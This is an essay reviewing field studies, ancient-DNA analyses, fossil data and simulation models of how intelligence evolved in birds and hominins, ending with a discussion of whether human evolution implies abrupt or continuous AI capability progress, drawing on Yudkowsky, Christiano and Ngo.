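Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. In one task, a bird had to walk round to the open end of a transparent tube instead of pecking at the food through its side. In the other three, it had to learn which shade of blue marked a food well, learn the opposite rule the next day, and remember where food was hidden. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 64.6% of the variation in performance. Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks.

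Among the 22 females with suitable data, those with higher overall scores also raised more chicks to fledging and to independence each year, and group size did not explain the difference. The researchers could not make the same comparison for males because males from outside the group father more than 82% of the chicks.

That looks like selection for ability, but 22 birds is a small sample, and nobody changed a female's ability to see whether her breeding success changed with it. Good condition might explain both the performance and the breeding success, as with the birds that lay early. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, points out that body size and condition have the largest influence on reproductive success, which makes an effect of cleverness hard to detect. Ashton and colleagues found no link between body size and test performance, but body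 size is only one aspect of condition. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, questions whether the factor common to the four tasks is ability, since a strongly motivated bird could do well on all four.

It is also unclear how much of this ability the young inherit, because group size seems to affect magpies during their lifetimes. The researchers found no link between group size and performance in juveniles 100 days after they left the nest. They found a strong link at 200 and 300 days, but tested only 15 and 10 birds at those ages. Adults stay in the same groups for years, and large genetic differences between groups are unlikely because so many chicks have fathers from other groups. Ashton and colleagues therefore think life in a large group helps a young bird's abilities develop. If the same happens in primates, some of the link between group size and ability across species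 may reflect upbringing rather than evolved differences.

It is less clear that the magpies' abilities help them win contests. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, birds that had aggressive encounters with more members of their group did worse on a learning task, while frequent victims of aggression in the breeding season did better. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* reports that young birds did better if they received aggression from more individuals or responded to more individuals' calls. Perhaps a bird that others often attack has to learn the warning signs. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* reports no link between performance and contact with birds outside the group.

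### Great tits and babblers

In *Cognitive ability influences reproductive life history variation in the wild*, Cole and colleagues (2012) briefly brought 468 wild great tits into captivity, gave them an unfamiliar problem, then released them and followed their breeding. Females that solved the problem laid more eggs but also deserted their nests more often. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so there was little or no overall selection on problem-solving.

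A researcher would have concluded that selection favoured problem-solving from egg counts alone, but that it acted against problem-solving from counts of deserted nests alone. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* makes the same point with a diagram of paths from mental abilities through behaviour to number of young.

Researchers may have caused some of the losses. *An Experimental Test of a Causal Link* reports that the females deserted after people disturbed their nests. In another population, pairs in which at least one parent solved a problem laid more eggs and fledged more young. The experiment in the same paper tested whether having a large brood instead leads parents to solve problems. Changing the number of chicks in a nest did not affect whether the parents succeeded, so that explanation looks unlikely.

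*Personality and problem-solving performance explain competitive ability in the wild* (2012) found that great tits that were good at solving problems were poor competitors, a counterexample to the idea that cleverness is mainly a way to win. Problem-solving may be an alternative for birds that cannot compete for food. Competition could still favour problem-solving in that case, because the losers would benefit from finding another way to eat. Great tits solve problems with their beaks and compete by force, so the result might not apply to monkeys that gain rank by choosing allies.

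In southern pied babblers, the relationship between cognitive performance and breeding success was the opposite of that in magpies. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, tested 38 wild birds and found that those with better overall performance fledged fewer young. Measured selection on general ability in the wild therefore differs in direction, even among cooperatively breeding birds. A few years of breeding records also cannot show whether this selection has lasted for centuries.

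### Genetic evidence from recent human history

For humans, researchers can follow genetic variants through time. They usually combine many of them into a polygenic score, which *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* defines as

score = sum over all variants of (estimated effect of the variant × number of copies the person carries)

The estimated effects come from genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of variants for a statistical link with a trait. Suppose one variant is associated with 0.02 extra years of schooling per copy and another with 0.01 fewer years. Someone with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03 years. Real scores involve many more variants. *A sequence variant associating with educational attainment also affects childhood cognition* used 101,605 in a score for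 Icelanders.

The estimated effects may not be causal, because ancestry can confound them. If northerners in some country have better schools, any variant that is more common in the north will appear to increase schooling. Family background can also confound them, because parents pass on variants and also create the home in which a child grows up. A variant that makes parents more likely to read to their children may appear to affect the children's own learning. Studies within families can partly separate inheritance from upbringing, for example by checking whether parents' variants matter even when the child did not inherit them.

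Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, applied such scores to DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people. Migration can change how common a variant is without any selection, so the researchers used the genetic similarity between every pair of individuals to predict how common each variant should be, then tested whether including when people lived improved the prediction.

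Without the correction, the score for height showed a very strong trend over time, but the correction reduced the trend to a size that chance could explain.

Among the trends that remained, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Assuming 28-year generations, the intelligence-test score rose by an average of about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. Most of the increase occurred before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trends approached zero.

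Akbari and colleagues checked whether ancestry might still explain the schooling result by repeating the analysis with effects estimated in East Asians, whose population history does not share the same pattern. They found the trend again. Effects from family-based studies also gave a positive trend, though the evidence was much weaker because those studies are smaller. Selection therefore probably acted on at least some of these variants.

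But selection for intelligence is much less certain. Intelligence tests and household income in the modern sense did not exist 8,000 years ago, and there were no schools for most of the period, so the variants may have had quite different effects then. Many of the variants associated with more schooling today are also associated with a lower risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes. The scores may therefore have risen as a correlated response to selection on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues also tried to separate the part of the schooling score that reflects mental ability from the part that reflects other qualities, such as persistence. Both parts showed signs of selection, and the difference between them was not significant. The score for brain volume showed no trend.

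The direction of selection has changed in at least one place. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that selection had lowered the genetic score for schooling in Iceland over the past century, a finding Akbari and colleagues note in discussing earlier research. People with higher scores were having fewer children, even though schooling was probably more useful in Iceland than ever before. A trait can therefore be valuable to the people who have it without being favoured by selection.

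None of this supports claims that some populations are genetically more intelligent than others. Akbari and colleagues correct for genetic differences between populations and look for change over time. Comparing the average scores of two living populations would reintroduce the confounding, and a tiny bias in each of thousands of estimated effects can add up to a large false difference. Scores also predict less well outside the group that supplied the data. As *Lottery, luck, or legacy* notes, participants in such studies almost always have European ancestry and tend to be relatively wealthy. The heritability of schooling doesn't support these claims either. It ranges from 17% to over 40%, depending on the method and the sample, but it describes variation among people within a particular setting. Two populations with different schools could differ greatly in education without any genetic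 difference between them.

Ancient DNA also covers only the last part of human evolution, long after brains had reached their modern size. David Reich, the geneticist who led the project with Ali Akbari, told The Debrief (*10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*) that the most important period was between 1 and 2 million years ago, which ancient DNA cannot reach.

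## Fossils and simulations of human brain growth

The evidence for the period when human brains grew most comes from skulls, because the space inside a skull shows roughly how large a brain it held. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, the upright-walking apes from which our genus, *Homo*, probably descends, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. Brain size tripled in about four million years. If a generation lasts 23 years, the average gain was only about 0.005 cubic centimetres per generation.

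Not every branch of the human family evolved a larger brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, a southern African species that lived at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis* nevertheless made sophisticated tools, which is another reason to be careful about treating brain volume as a measure of intelligence.

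### Gradual growth or jumps?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether brains grew gradually or in short bursts separated by long periods without change. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues gathered brain volumes for 285 fossil hominins. Hominins are humans and all extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. The date, body mass or species of many of these fossils is uncertain, so the team built 1,000 versions of the data, each with values drawn from the plausible range, and paired each version with a different possible family tree.

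A simple graph of brain size against time mixes two trends. Brain size may increase from earlier species to later ones, and it may also increase within a species over time. Püschel and colleagues separated the two trends and controlled for body mass. They found that brain size increased over time within species, but found no additional trend over time between species. The number of times a lineage had split did not help predict brain size either, so new species do not seem to have started with a sudden increase.

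Brain size also increased faster within more recent species, with a correlation of 0.74 between rate of increase and how recently the species lived. The increase was fastest in Neanderthals. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had already found acceleration by comparing several models of hominin brain size relative to body size. On a score where lower is better, a model with accelerating growth towards larger brains scored −23.4, one with accelerating change but no preferred direction scored −21.9, and one with steady growth scored −17.6. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a preferred direction.

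Püschel and colleagues conclude that selection for larger brains varied in strength between species and periods, which rules out a single weak pressure acting constantly for millions of years. They also reject a pattern of brief bursts separated by long pauses. The review *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes frequent periods of stasis, both within regions and across the Old World, and argues that social or other within-species processes should have produced a smoother pattern.

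The fossils are probably too sparse to settle this. The 285 skulls cover about seven million years, an average of one every 25,000 years, or about a thousand generations. Selection could have started, stopped and reversed many times between skulls, and a line fitted through the skulls of one species would show only the net result. Stasis is also weaker evidence against social causes than the review suggests, because ability stops rising in the earlier model of social competition even though the contests continue.

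The fossil record fits one part of Martin's account, that intelligence grew fast in the human line without a jump. It fits less well with the idea that evolution "briefly switched" to favouring intelligence, because the acceleration extends over several species and includes the Neanderthals, a separate branch. Püschel and colleagues note that one would expect this acceleration from feedback, in which larger brains make culture, technology, language or social life more elaborate, and these in turn make larger brains more useful.

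### Did selection act on brains or on bodies?

Hominins evolved larger bodies as well as larger brains. In laboratory animals, breeding for either trait changes the other, because some genes affect both. The larger brains in the fossil record could therefore have evolved because selection favored larger bodies, not because larger brains improved thinking.

Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, solved Lande's equation for the selection gradients, using the changes in the traits and their genetic variances and covariances.

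Suppose brain size and body size each have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If brains grow by 1 unit and bodies by 0.5, the selection gradient is 1 for the brain and zero for the body, so selection on the brain alone explains both changes. If brains grow by 1 unit while bodies stay the same, the gradients are 1.33 for the brain and −0.67 for the body. Selection must then have favoured smaller bodies, because selection for larger brains alone would also have increased body size.

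Nobody can measure genetic covariances in an extinct species, so Grabowski estimated how brain and body size vary together in modern humans, chimpanzees and other primates, using observed variation in place of genetic variation for most of these species. He applied the estimates to four transitions, from a chimpanzee-like ancestor through *Australopithecus afarensis*, early *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis* to modern humans. He found that strong selection for larger brains accounted for much of the change throughout. In the transition to *Homo erectus*, when both brains and bodies grew a great deal, selection for larger brains alone may have been enough to produce both increases.

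This result makes it unlikely that hominin brains grew only because bodies did, but it depends on the fossil averages and on the link between the two traits. In *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, the anthropologist John Hawks discusses an analysis that found the opposite pattern, with brains growing across the hominin line while bodies shrank, but doubts that it holds for hominins as a whole. Püschel and colleagues found no link between brain and body size within species, but this is weak evidence against Grabowski's method because their procedure would hide much of any link that existed. For the 184 of their 285 specimens that had no body mass estimate of their own, they drew one at random from other members of the species or from comparable fossils.

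Grabowski's analysis also includes only two traits. If selection acted on a third trait genetically linked to brain size, the calculation would attribute that trait's influence to the brain. The analysis therefore cannot show whether selection favoured larger brains for their effect on thinking, or what the thinking was for.

### A model built from energy

The biologist Mauricio González-Forero has tried to answer those questions with a mathematical model that predicts brain size in kilograms. He published its main results on human evolution with Andy Gardner in 2018 and extended the model in 2024. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains how the model works and compares its predictions with fossils.

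The individuals in the model are all female. Each has brain tissue, ovarian follicles that are almost ready to release an egg, and other body tissue. Her energy budget is her resting metabolic rate, which rises less than proportionally with body mass. She uses this energy to maintain the tissue she has and to grow more, and any energy she uses to grow her brain can't be used to grow other tissue. The genes that evolve in the model control how she divides her growth energy at each age.

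A kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year to maintain, compared with 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. A brain of 1.3 kilograms therefore uses as much energy as 13 or 14 kilograms of the rest of the body. Half of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which the model measures in terabytes. Once learning levels off in adulthood, all of that energy goes into remembering, so

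adult skill = (share of brain energy spent on skills × maintenance energy per kilogram of brain × brain mass) ÷ energy needed to remember one terabyte for a year

With a share of 0.5, a brain of 1.276 kilograms and 50 megajoules per terabyte, the result is about 4 terabytes of skill. On these assumptions, an adult with a brain twice as heavy has twice as much skill.

Skill helps a female obtain energy. She may face an ecological challenge, such as foraging alone, or a cooperative one, such as foraging with a partner of the same age. She may also have to outwit another individual, or join a partner to compete against another pair. The more often she succeeds, the more energy she has and the more tissue of every kind she can support. Maternal care makes up for a young female's lack of skill.

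Finally, her fertility is proportional to the mass of her follicles, and her chance of surviving from one age to the next doesn't depend on her traits. Growing a large brain in childhood delays reproduction, so selection favors it only if the brain's skills later bring in enough energy to support more follicles.

### The mix of challenges

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, searched for the mix of the four challenges that best reproduced modern human brains and bodies. The best mix was about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. With this mix, the model also produced a long childhood followed by adolescence, with roughly the right timing.

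In the simulations, about 60% of the challenges that individuals face are ecological, and the remaining 40% do not add to brain growth. The Scientist's *What Made Human Brains So Big?* misreported the 60% as the environment's share of the increase in brain size. In the scenarios that fit *Homo* species, ecological challenges enlarge the brain and social ones shrink it. The mix that best fits Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger than ours in these data, is 80% ecological challenges and 20% cooperative ones. Cooperation reduces brain size because an individual can rely on a partner's skill and spend less energy growing her own brain.

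Another condition for human-sized brains in the model is that additional skills continue to raise a female's success substantially. If the first few skills bring most of the benefit, brains stay at the size of *Homo erectus* or smaller. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might meet this condition, since an individual with a large store of accumulated knowledge to learn from can keep learning useful things. The model places the change between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, which agrees with evidence from stone tools that knowledge began to accumulate at about that time. But the model does not include culture itself, only a curve that culture might explain.

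The mix of challenges should be treated with similar caution. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come directly from data, mostly on energy use, growth and survival. Five others were adjusted by hand until the simulated individuals grew in a roughly human way, and the three that set the mix of challenges were chosen to give the best fit. Nobody has measured how often early humans faced each kind of challenge. The model implies that the earliest species got most of their food cooperatively, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this fits poorly with evidence from chimpanzees, in which cooperative feeding varies from place to place.

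### Why arms races fail in the model

The arms race that several social accounts of intelligence describe occurs in the model. If learning keeps bringing benefits, more competition between individuals produces larger brains, but also smaller bodies than those of modern humans. If the benefits of learning fall off quickly, more competition produces smaller brains. Even moderate competition can leave individuals with hardly any brain or body growth.

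The reason is that the contests are over energy, which the brain also needs. As rivals become more skilled, each female gets less energy from the same skill, while her brain uses as much as before. Eventually a large brain is no longer worth growing, and females that stay small and reproduce early leave more offspring. With frequent competition between groups and a lot of cooperation within them, brain size can also rise and fall in cycles.

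In the simpler competition model described earlier, ability settled at a stable level because losing contests did not make brain tissue harder to sustain. González-Forero's result therefore applies best to contests over food. His model has no males, mating or ranks, so it does not test whether brains grew because clever individuals won mates. The model tests whether competition produces a human-sized brain in a human-sized body, a more demanding question than whether competition can favour intelligence.

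### Is the human brain a by-product?

The 2018 version of the model could calculate only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also simulates the path to it. The simulation starts with *Australopithecus*-like individuals and then switches to the mix of challenges and the learning curve that fit modern humans. Brains and bodies immediately develop to about the size of *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, without any genetic change. Over the following generations, adult brains grow from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms and bodies from about 30 to 50 kilograms.

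González-Forero then separates the change in brain size into selection and genetic covariance, as Lande's equation does:

change in brain size is proportional to the sum, over all ages, of (genetic covariance of brain size with follicles at that age × selection gradient of follicles at that age)

Adult brain size covaries negatively with follicles early in life and positively with follicles later in life. The positive covariance outweighs the negative, so larger brains evolve. Setting the covariance to zero stops brain size from evolving. González-Forero concludes that direct selection for brain size did not cause the increase in the model. In the 2025 paper, he and Gómez-Robles call the human brain a "spandrel", a term that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for a by-product of selection for something else.

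This conclusion follows from how the model defines fitness. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so no other trait can be under direct selection, whatever happens in the simulation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say that the result necessarily follows from these assumptions and is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". By the same reasoning, a nutcracker's ability to remember where it stored its food would be a by-product of selection for egg production.

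The calculation resembles that of the second biologist in the monkey example, who included rank in the regression and found no selection on ability, but with follicles in place of rank. The by-product claim depends on why brains and follicles are linked. In the model, separate genes with independent mutations control the growth of each tissue, so the link can come only from development. Brains and follicles compete for energy, which makes the covariance negative early on. Later, a larger brain holds more skill, skill brings in energy, and energy supports more follicles. A female who acquired more skill without any change in her genes would still be more fertile, so this is mediated selection, unlike the case of the monkeys whose ability merely shared genes with parasite resistance.

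The model's measure of "total selection" supports this reading. It works like Morrissey's extended gradient and captures the sense of selection that matters for Martin's claim. Total selection on brain size is positive when the expansion begins and becomes slightly negative near the end, while total selection on skill weakens but stays positive throughout.

González-Forero is wary of total selection because it combines selection with what he calls developmental constraint. A change in the mix of challenges alters how bodies develop but leaves the relationship between follicles and fertility unchanged. This way of dividing the mathematics is consistent, but it treats the usefulness of skill for getting food as part of development, and that usefulness is what the ecological and social accounts of intelligence differ over.

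Two of the findings about constraint do not depend only on how the term is defined. First, slightly smaller brains would raise fitness by the end of the simulation, but they do not evolve because genes control the energy that goes into growth, not brain size itself. Second, under the conditions that fit modern humans, a population with small-bodied ancestors can lose its brain almost entirely, while one with larger-bodied ancestors evolves a human brain. The same pressures could therefore have had very different effects in different lines of apes.

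González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite evidence of genetic links between brains and fertility in real people. For example, many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, and some mutations that affect male reproduction also cause an unusually large head. These findings suggest that some genes affect both organs directly. They are not good evidence for the link in the model, which comes from energy.

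The fossils test the model more directly, and the results are mixed. The model matches the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, though the mix of challenges was chosen to achieve that. The simulated evolution toward those sizes is less realistic. If each step of the simulation represents 11,500 years, the brains of *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final size within about 1.1 million years of a *Homo habilis*-like starting point, much earlier than in the fossil record. The simulated brains of *Homo habilis* swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before they settle. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles attribute some of this to the sudden change in conditions, which was probably more gradual in reality.

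The by-product claim and Grabowski's finding can both be true of the same population because they address different questions. Grabowski asked whether selection favoured larger brains among individuals of the same body size, while González-Forero asked whether it favoured them among individuals with the same number of follicles. González-Forero also fairly objects that Grabowski assumed that selection on other traits did not matter and that genetic covariances stayed constant for millions of years.

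### Simulations in which rivals or culture do the work

Other simulations produce large brains through social competition. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) models a population of about 100 in which males compete for mates. Genes control how easily a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold, and increases in either trait reduce his survival. Males occasionally invent strategies and learn others by copying. Those who know more and better strategies win more contests, and in the standard version a male who wins all his contests fertilises ten females.

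Learning ability and brain capacity barely increase for the first 5,000 to 25,000 generations of the simulation. Mutations for either trait alone tend to disappear, because a male gains nothing from room for many strategies if he cannot learn them, or from learning ability if he has nowhere to store what he learns or nobody to learn from. Once both traits happen to persist together for long enough, males begin to copy one another, and both traits increase quickly for several thousand generations. The growth ends when the loss of survival outweighs the gain in matings, or when capacity reaches a maximum that the programmers set.

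Selection follows the same rules before and during this burst, so an abrupt rise in human intelligence would not show that evolution had begun to reward something new. But brains in the simulation become large within 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or roughly 100,000 to 250,000 years, whereas hominin brains grew over millions of years. Gavrilets and Vose say that they aimed to test whether the idea is plausible, and that the model should not be applied directly to human history.

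Unlike González-Forero's, this arms race does not collapse, because the males compete for females, whose number does not fall as the males become cleverer. The model holds the population near a fixed size even though larger brains lower survival. The males also don't need to win contests to feed their brains.

Markov and Markov point out in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) that a process like this does not depend on what the strategies are for. It can work with any skill that is mentally demanding, that individuals can copy accurately, and that helps them reproduce. For instance, a male might win mates by hunting well. Gavrilets and Vose's simulation therefore shows that competition for mates can drive the growth of intelligence, but not that the intelligence has to be social.

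In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) considers conflict between groups. The evolving trait is collaborative ability, α, which determines how well individual efforts combine. If *n* members each make the same effort, the group achieves *n*^α times what one member could achieve alone. A group of eight achieves about 2.8 times as much if α is 0.5, and 8 times as much if α is 1.

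Gavrilets compares groups that work together against nature, as in hunting, with groups that fight each other. In both cases members share the rewards equally, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. When groups work against nature, collaborative ability evolves only if it is already fairly high, the group is small and the benefits are large. It evolves much more easily when groups fight, because each has to outdo its neighbours rather than just do well enough to catch prey. Gavrilets infers that collaboration probably began with fighting and that hunters made use of it later.

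In his model, the ability that evolves in conflicts is approximately 1/*s* − (*n* − 1)/ln *n*, where *s* is the fraction of fitness that an individual loses for each unit of ability and *n* is the size of the group. In groups of eight, a loss of 0.2 gives an ability of about 1.6, but with a loss of 0.4 ability does not rise above its starting level. In groups of 12, even a loss of 0.2 gives an ability of only about 0.6. Since nobody knows *s* for early humans, the model shows only that group conflict could have favoured intelligence.

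González-Forero and Gardner found that competition between groups usually made brains smaller. The contrast with Gavrilets's model again comes from the consequences of losing. In Gavrilets's model, losing groups may die out, and the offspring of winning groups replace them. In the energy model, losers only get less energy, so an individual can grow a smaller brain and depend on her partner. Groups in Gavrilets's model can replace one another every generation, which is probably much faster than in reality, and he notes that slower replacement might change the result.

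A third approach to social competition uses artificial neural networks, which are simple simulated brains. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) let these networks evolve while playing games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Intelligent strategies created selection for still more intelligence, even though the games were about when to cooperate.

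In Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, what matters is how much useful knowledge an individual has. The knowledge might concern food, predators or rivals, and the simulation makes no distinction between them. Individuals can work things out for themselves or copy others, but they cannot know more than their brains can hold. Their chance of dying is

(brain size² ÷ 10,000) × e^(−λ × knowledge ÷ brain size)

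where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 1, filling the brain with knowledge reduces that to about 9%. A large brain is therefore a burden unless there is enough to learn.

Groups with more knowledge can support more members, and larger groups contain more knowledge to copy. Under narrow conditions, brain size, group size and knowledge then increase together, along with the length of childhood. Copying must be accurate, and individuals must be able to identify and learn from knowledgeable people other than their parents.

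Competition to reproduce has a different effect in this simulation than in Gavrilets and Vose's earlier one, where abilities rise further when the most successful males have more mates. Here, brains grow quickly at first if the most knowledgeable individuals have most of the offspring, but variation falls, so the population has less to gain from copying and is more likely to die out. Muthukrishna and colleagues find that culture is more likely to take off when reproduction is shared fairly evenly, as in mostly monogamous societies.

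| What intelligence is useful for | Disadvantage of a larger brain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting energy, alone, with a partner or from rivals | It uses energy needed for growth and reproduction | Human-sized brains if most challenges are ecological |
| Winning mates | It lowers survival | A long delay, then rapid growth |
| Helping a group to defeat other groups | It lowers fitness by a set amount | Growth if the disadvantage and the groups are small |
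| Storing any useful knowledge | It raises the risk of death unless knowledge fills it | Brains, groups and childhoods grow together if copying is accurate |

Brains can grow larger in each of these models, so that result is weak evidence for any of them. The energy model has an advantage because it uses measured energy requirements and predicts sizes that researchers can compare with fossils, while the others measure brains in arbitrary units. It is therefore a serious problem for the claim that intelligence increased only because it helped individuals win social contests, at least when those contests were over food. The model leaves out competition over mates, so it is not much of a problem for that explanation.

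A fairer comparison of the ecological and social accounts may now be possible, because a single run of the energy model takes three or four minutes instead of three or four days. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose running many variants and keeping those that best match both the fossils and the way children grow. If one variant included both males who compete for mates and skills that help individuals survive, researchers could test the two accounts against the same skulls.

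## The argument that AI progress will be smoother than human evolution

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly five million years ago. The two species still have much in common, but only humans have developed science and landed on the Moon. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, argued from this contrast that AI might become powerful very abruptly. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he said that chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA and have almost the same brain areas, some of them smaller than ours. He argued that five million years is too short for evolution to build complicated new machinery, so a small addition to an ape's brain must have made the difference. If AI is similar, developers might add one ingredient to an unimpressive system and find that it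 outperforms everything else.

Forecasters call the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative ability the *takeoff*, and they call it continuous if it has no sudden jumps. Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff includes a reply to the chimpanzee comparison. According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, the reply comes from a 2018 blog post by Christiano, and its name comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who assessed the reply in 2020.

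### How much could have changed?

Yudkowsky developed the comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees', but an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection. If size were all that mattered, the evolution of modern humans from *Australopithecus* would probably have taken much less time. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference lies in how the brain processes information.

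Evolution had limited time to improve that processing, because some mutations help only after an earlier one has become common. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With an advantage of 1% and a population of 10,000, that is about 1,800 generations. Five million years contain about 217,000 generations of 23 years each, enough for only about 120 such mutations to spread one after another, although unrelated improvements can spread at the same time.

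The paper also suggests that selection on brains may have become much stronger in the human line, because success among early humans probably depended on brains far more than success among scorpions does. This would weaken the comparison, since the gap between chimpanzees and humans could then reflect a great deal of selection rather than a small change with a huge effect. Christiano's argument starts from a similar idea.

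### Christiano's answer

In a passage that Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes, Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. It must depend on them a little, or humans would never have evolved. But if selection hardly favoured these abilities, it is unsurprising that simple changes could improve them a great deal.

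As a species and its surroundings change, the benefit of a skill can change too, sometimes quickly. Suppose technological ability has a genetic variance of 0.5 and its selection gradient rises from 0.001 to 0.1. By Lande's equation, average ability then rises by 0.05 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.0005, which is a hundred times as fast but still a small change in each generation.

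One might object that evolution always favoured fitness, and that humans have now taken over the world. Christiano answers that selection cannot favour skills for their future benefit to distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains enormously.

AI developers, by contrast, will pursue usefulness at every stage. Christiano holds that whatever a process optimizes for tends to improve smoothly, while other measures can jump, so usefulness should grow smoothly. He accepts that something like a changing target occurs when developers train a single model, but he doesn't think it occurs in the field as a whole.

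The main claim of this argument is that human evolution tells us little about whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. The positive case for smooth progress comes from the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes the same view. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure that people cared about. The paper also infers from Christiano's reasoning that selecting for human-like success could produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

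### Ngo's two questions

Ngo separates general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills, so their main weakness is in cultural skills. Ngo estimated a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

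If Christiano's argument needs both answers to be "yes", and the two are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. A reader who calculated this asked why Ngo had become only slightly more confident in a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that the post answered an objection to one piece of evidence for a fast takeoff, so it could not change his confidence much.

Other readers found the question about animals ambiguous. If a simple change could transform a chimpanzee, perhaps a simple change could also transform an AI system, which would support Yudkowsky's view. Ngo explained that he meant changes that could result from a fairly short period of selection for culture, perhaps 100,000 years.

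Ngo's doubts about AI developers come partly from history. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, and Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted the benefits of culture by looking at chimpanzees. An idea that arrives late could cause a larger jump if computing power has grown in the meantime. Developers also leave most of a neural network's design to the training process. They may be unable to specify the abilities they want, and might instead train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over.

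Ngo also gives a reason to expect smoother progress in AI. A wild animal with large gaps in its abilities usually dies, but an AI system with large gaps can still be useful because people can make up for whatever it cannot do.

### Why other animals lack rich culture

Ngo considers three explanations, with a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why other animals lack rich culture | Probability | Implication for AI |
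|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without better general or social skills | 40% | An ability may become valuable abruptly |
| Selection does not directly favour it | 45% | The human jump came from a change of target, as Christiano argues |
| It is too complex for them to acquire | 15% | An ability may develop quickly once others are in place |

Selection might fail to favour culture because culture requires more than one animal. Language is useless without a listener, and a listener may be deceived or never help in return. But many kinds of helping behaviour have overcome such obstacles by starting among relatives, so Ngo finds it odd that useful culture did not. He still rates the explanation highly because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

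The explanation based on usefulness draws on work by Lewis and Laland about the accuracy of copying. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the chain. The expected number of individuals who have the skill, counting its inventor, is

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 90%, the skill reaches 10 individuals on average. At 95% it reaches 20. The same five-percentage-point gain matters much less when copying is poor, since going from 50% to 55% raises the number only from 2 to 2.2.

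Complicated techniques need even more accurate copying. If a technique has ten steps and learners get each one right 95% of the time, they reproduce the whole technique 60% of the time, and it reaches only 2.5 individuals on average. With 99% accuracy per step, it reaches more than 10. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes how inaccurate copying limits how far culture can develop, because each learner has to reinvent much of what earlier generations knew.

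A reader pointed out that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so better copying might add skills to a culture gradually, even if each one arrives abruptly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but that copying accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

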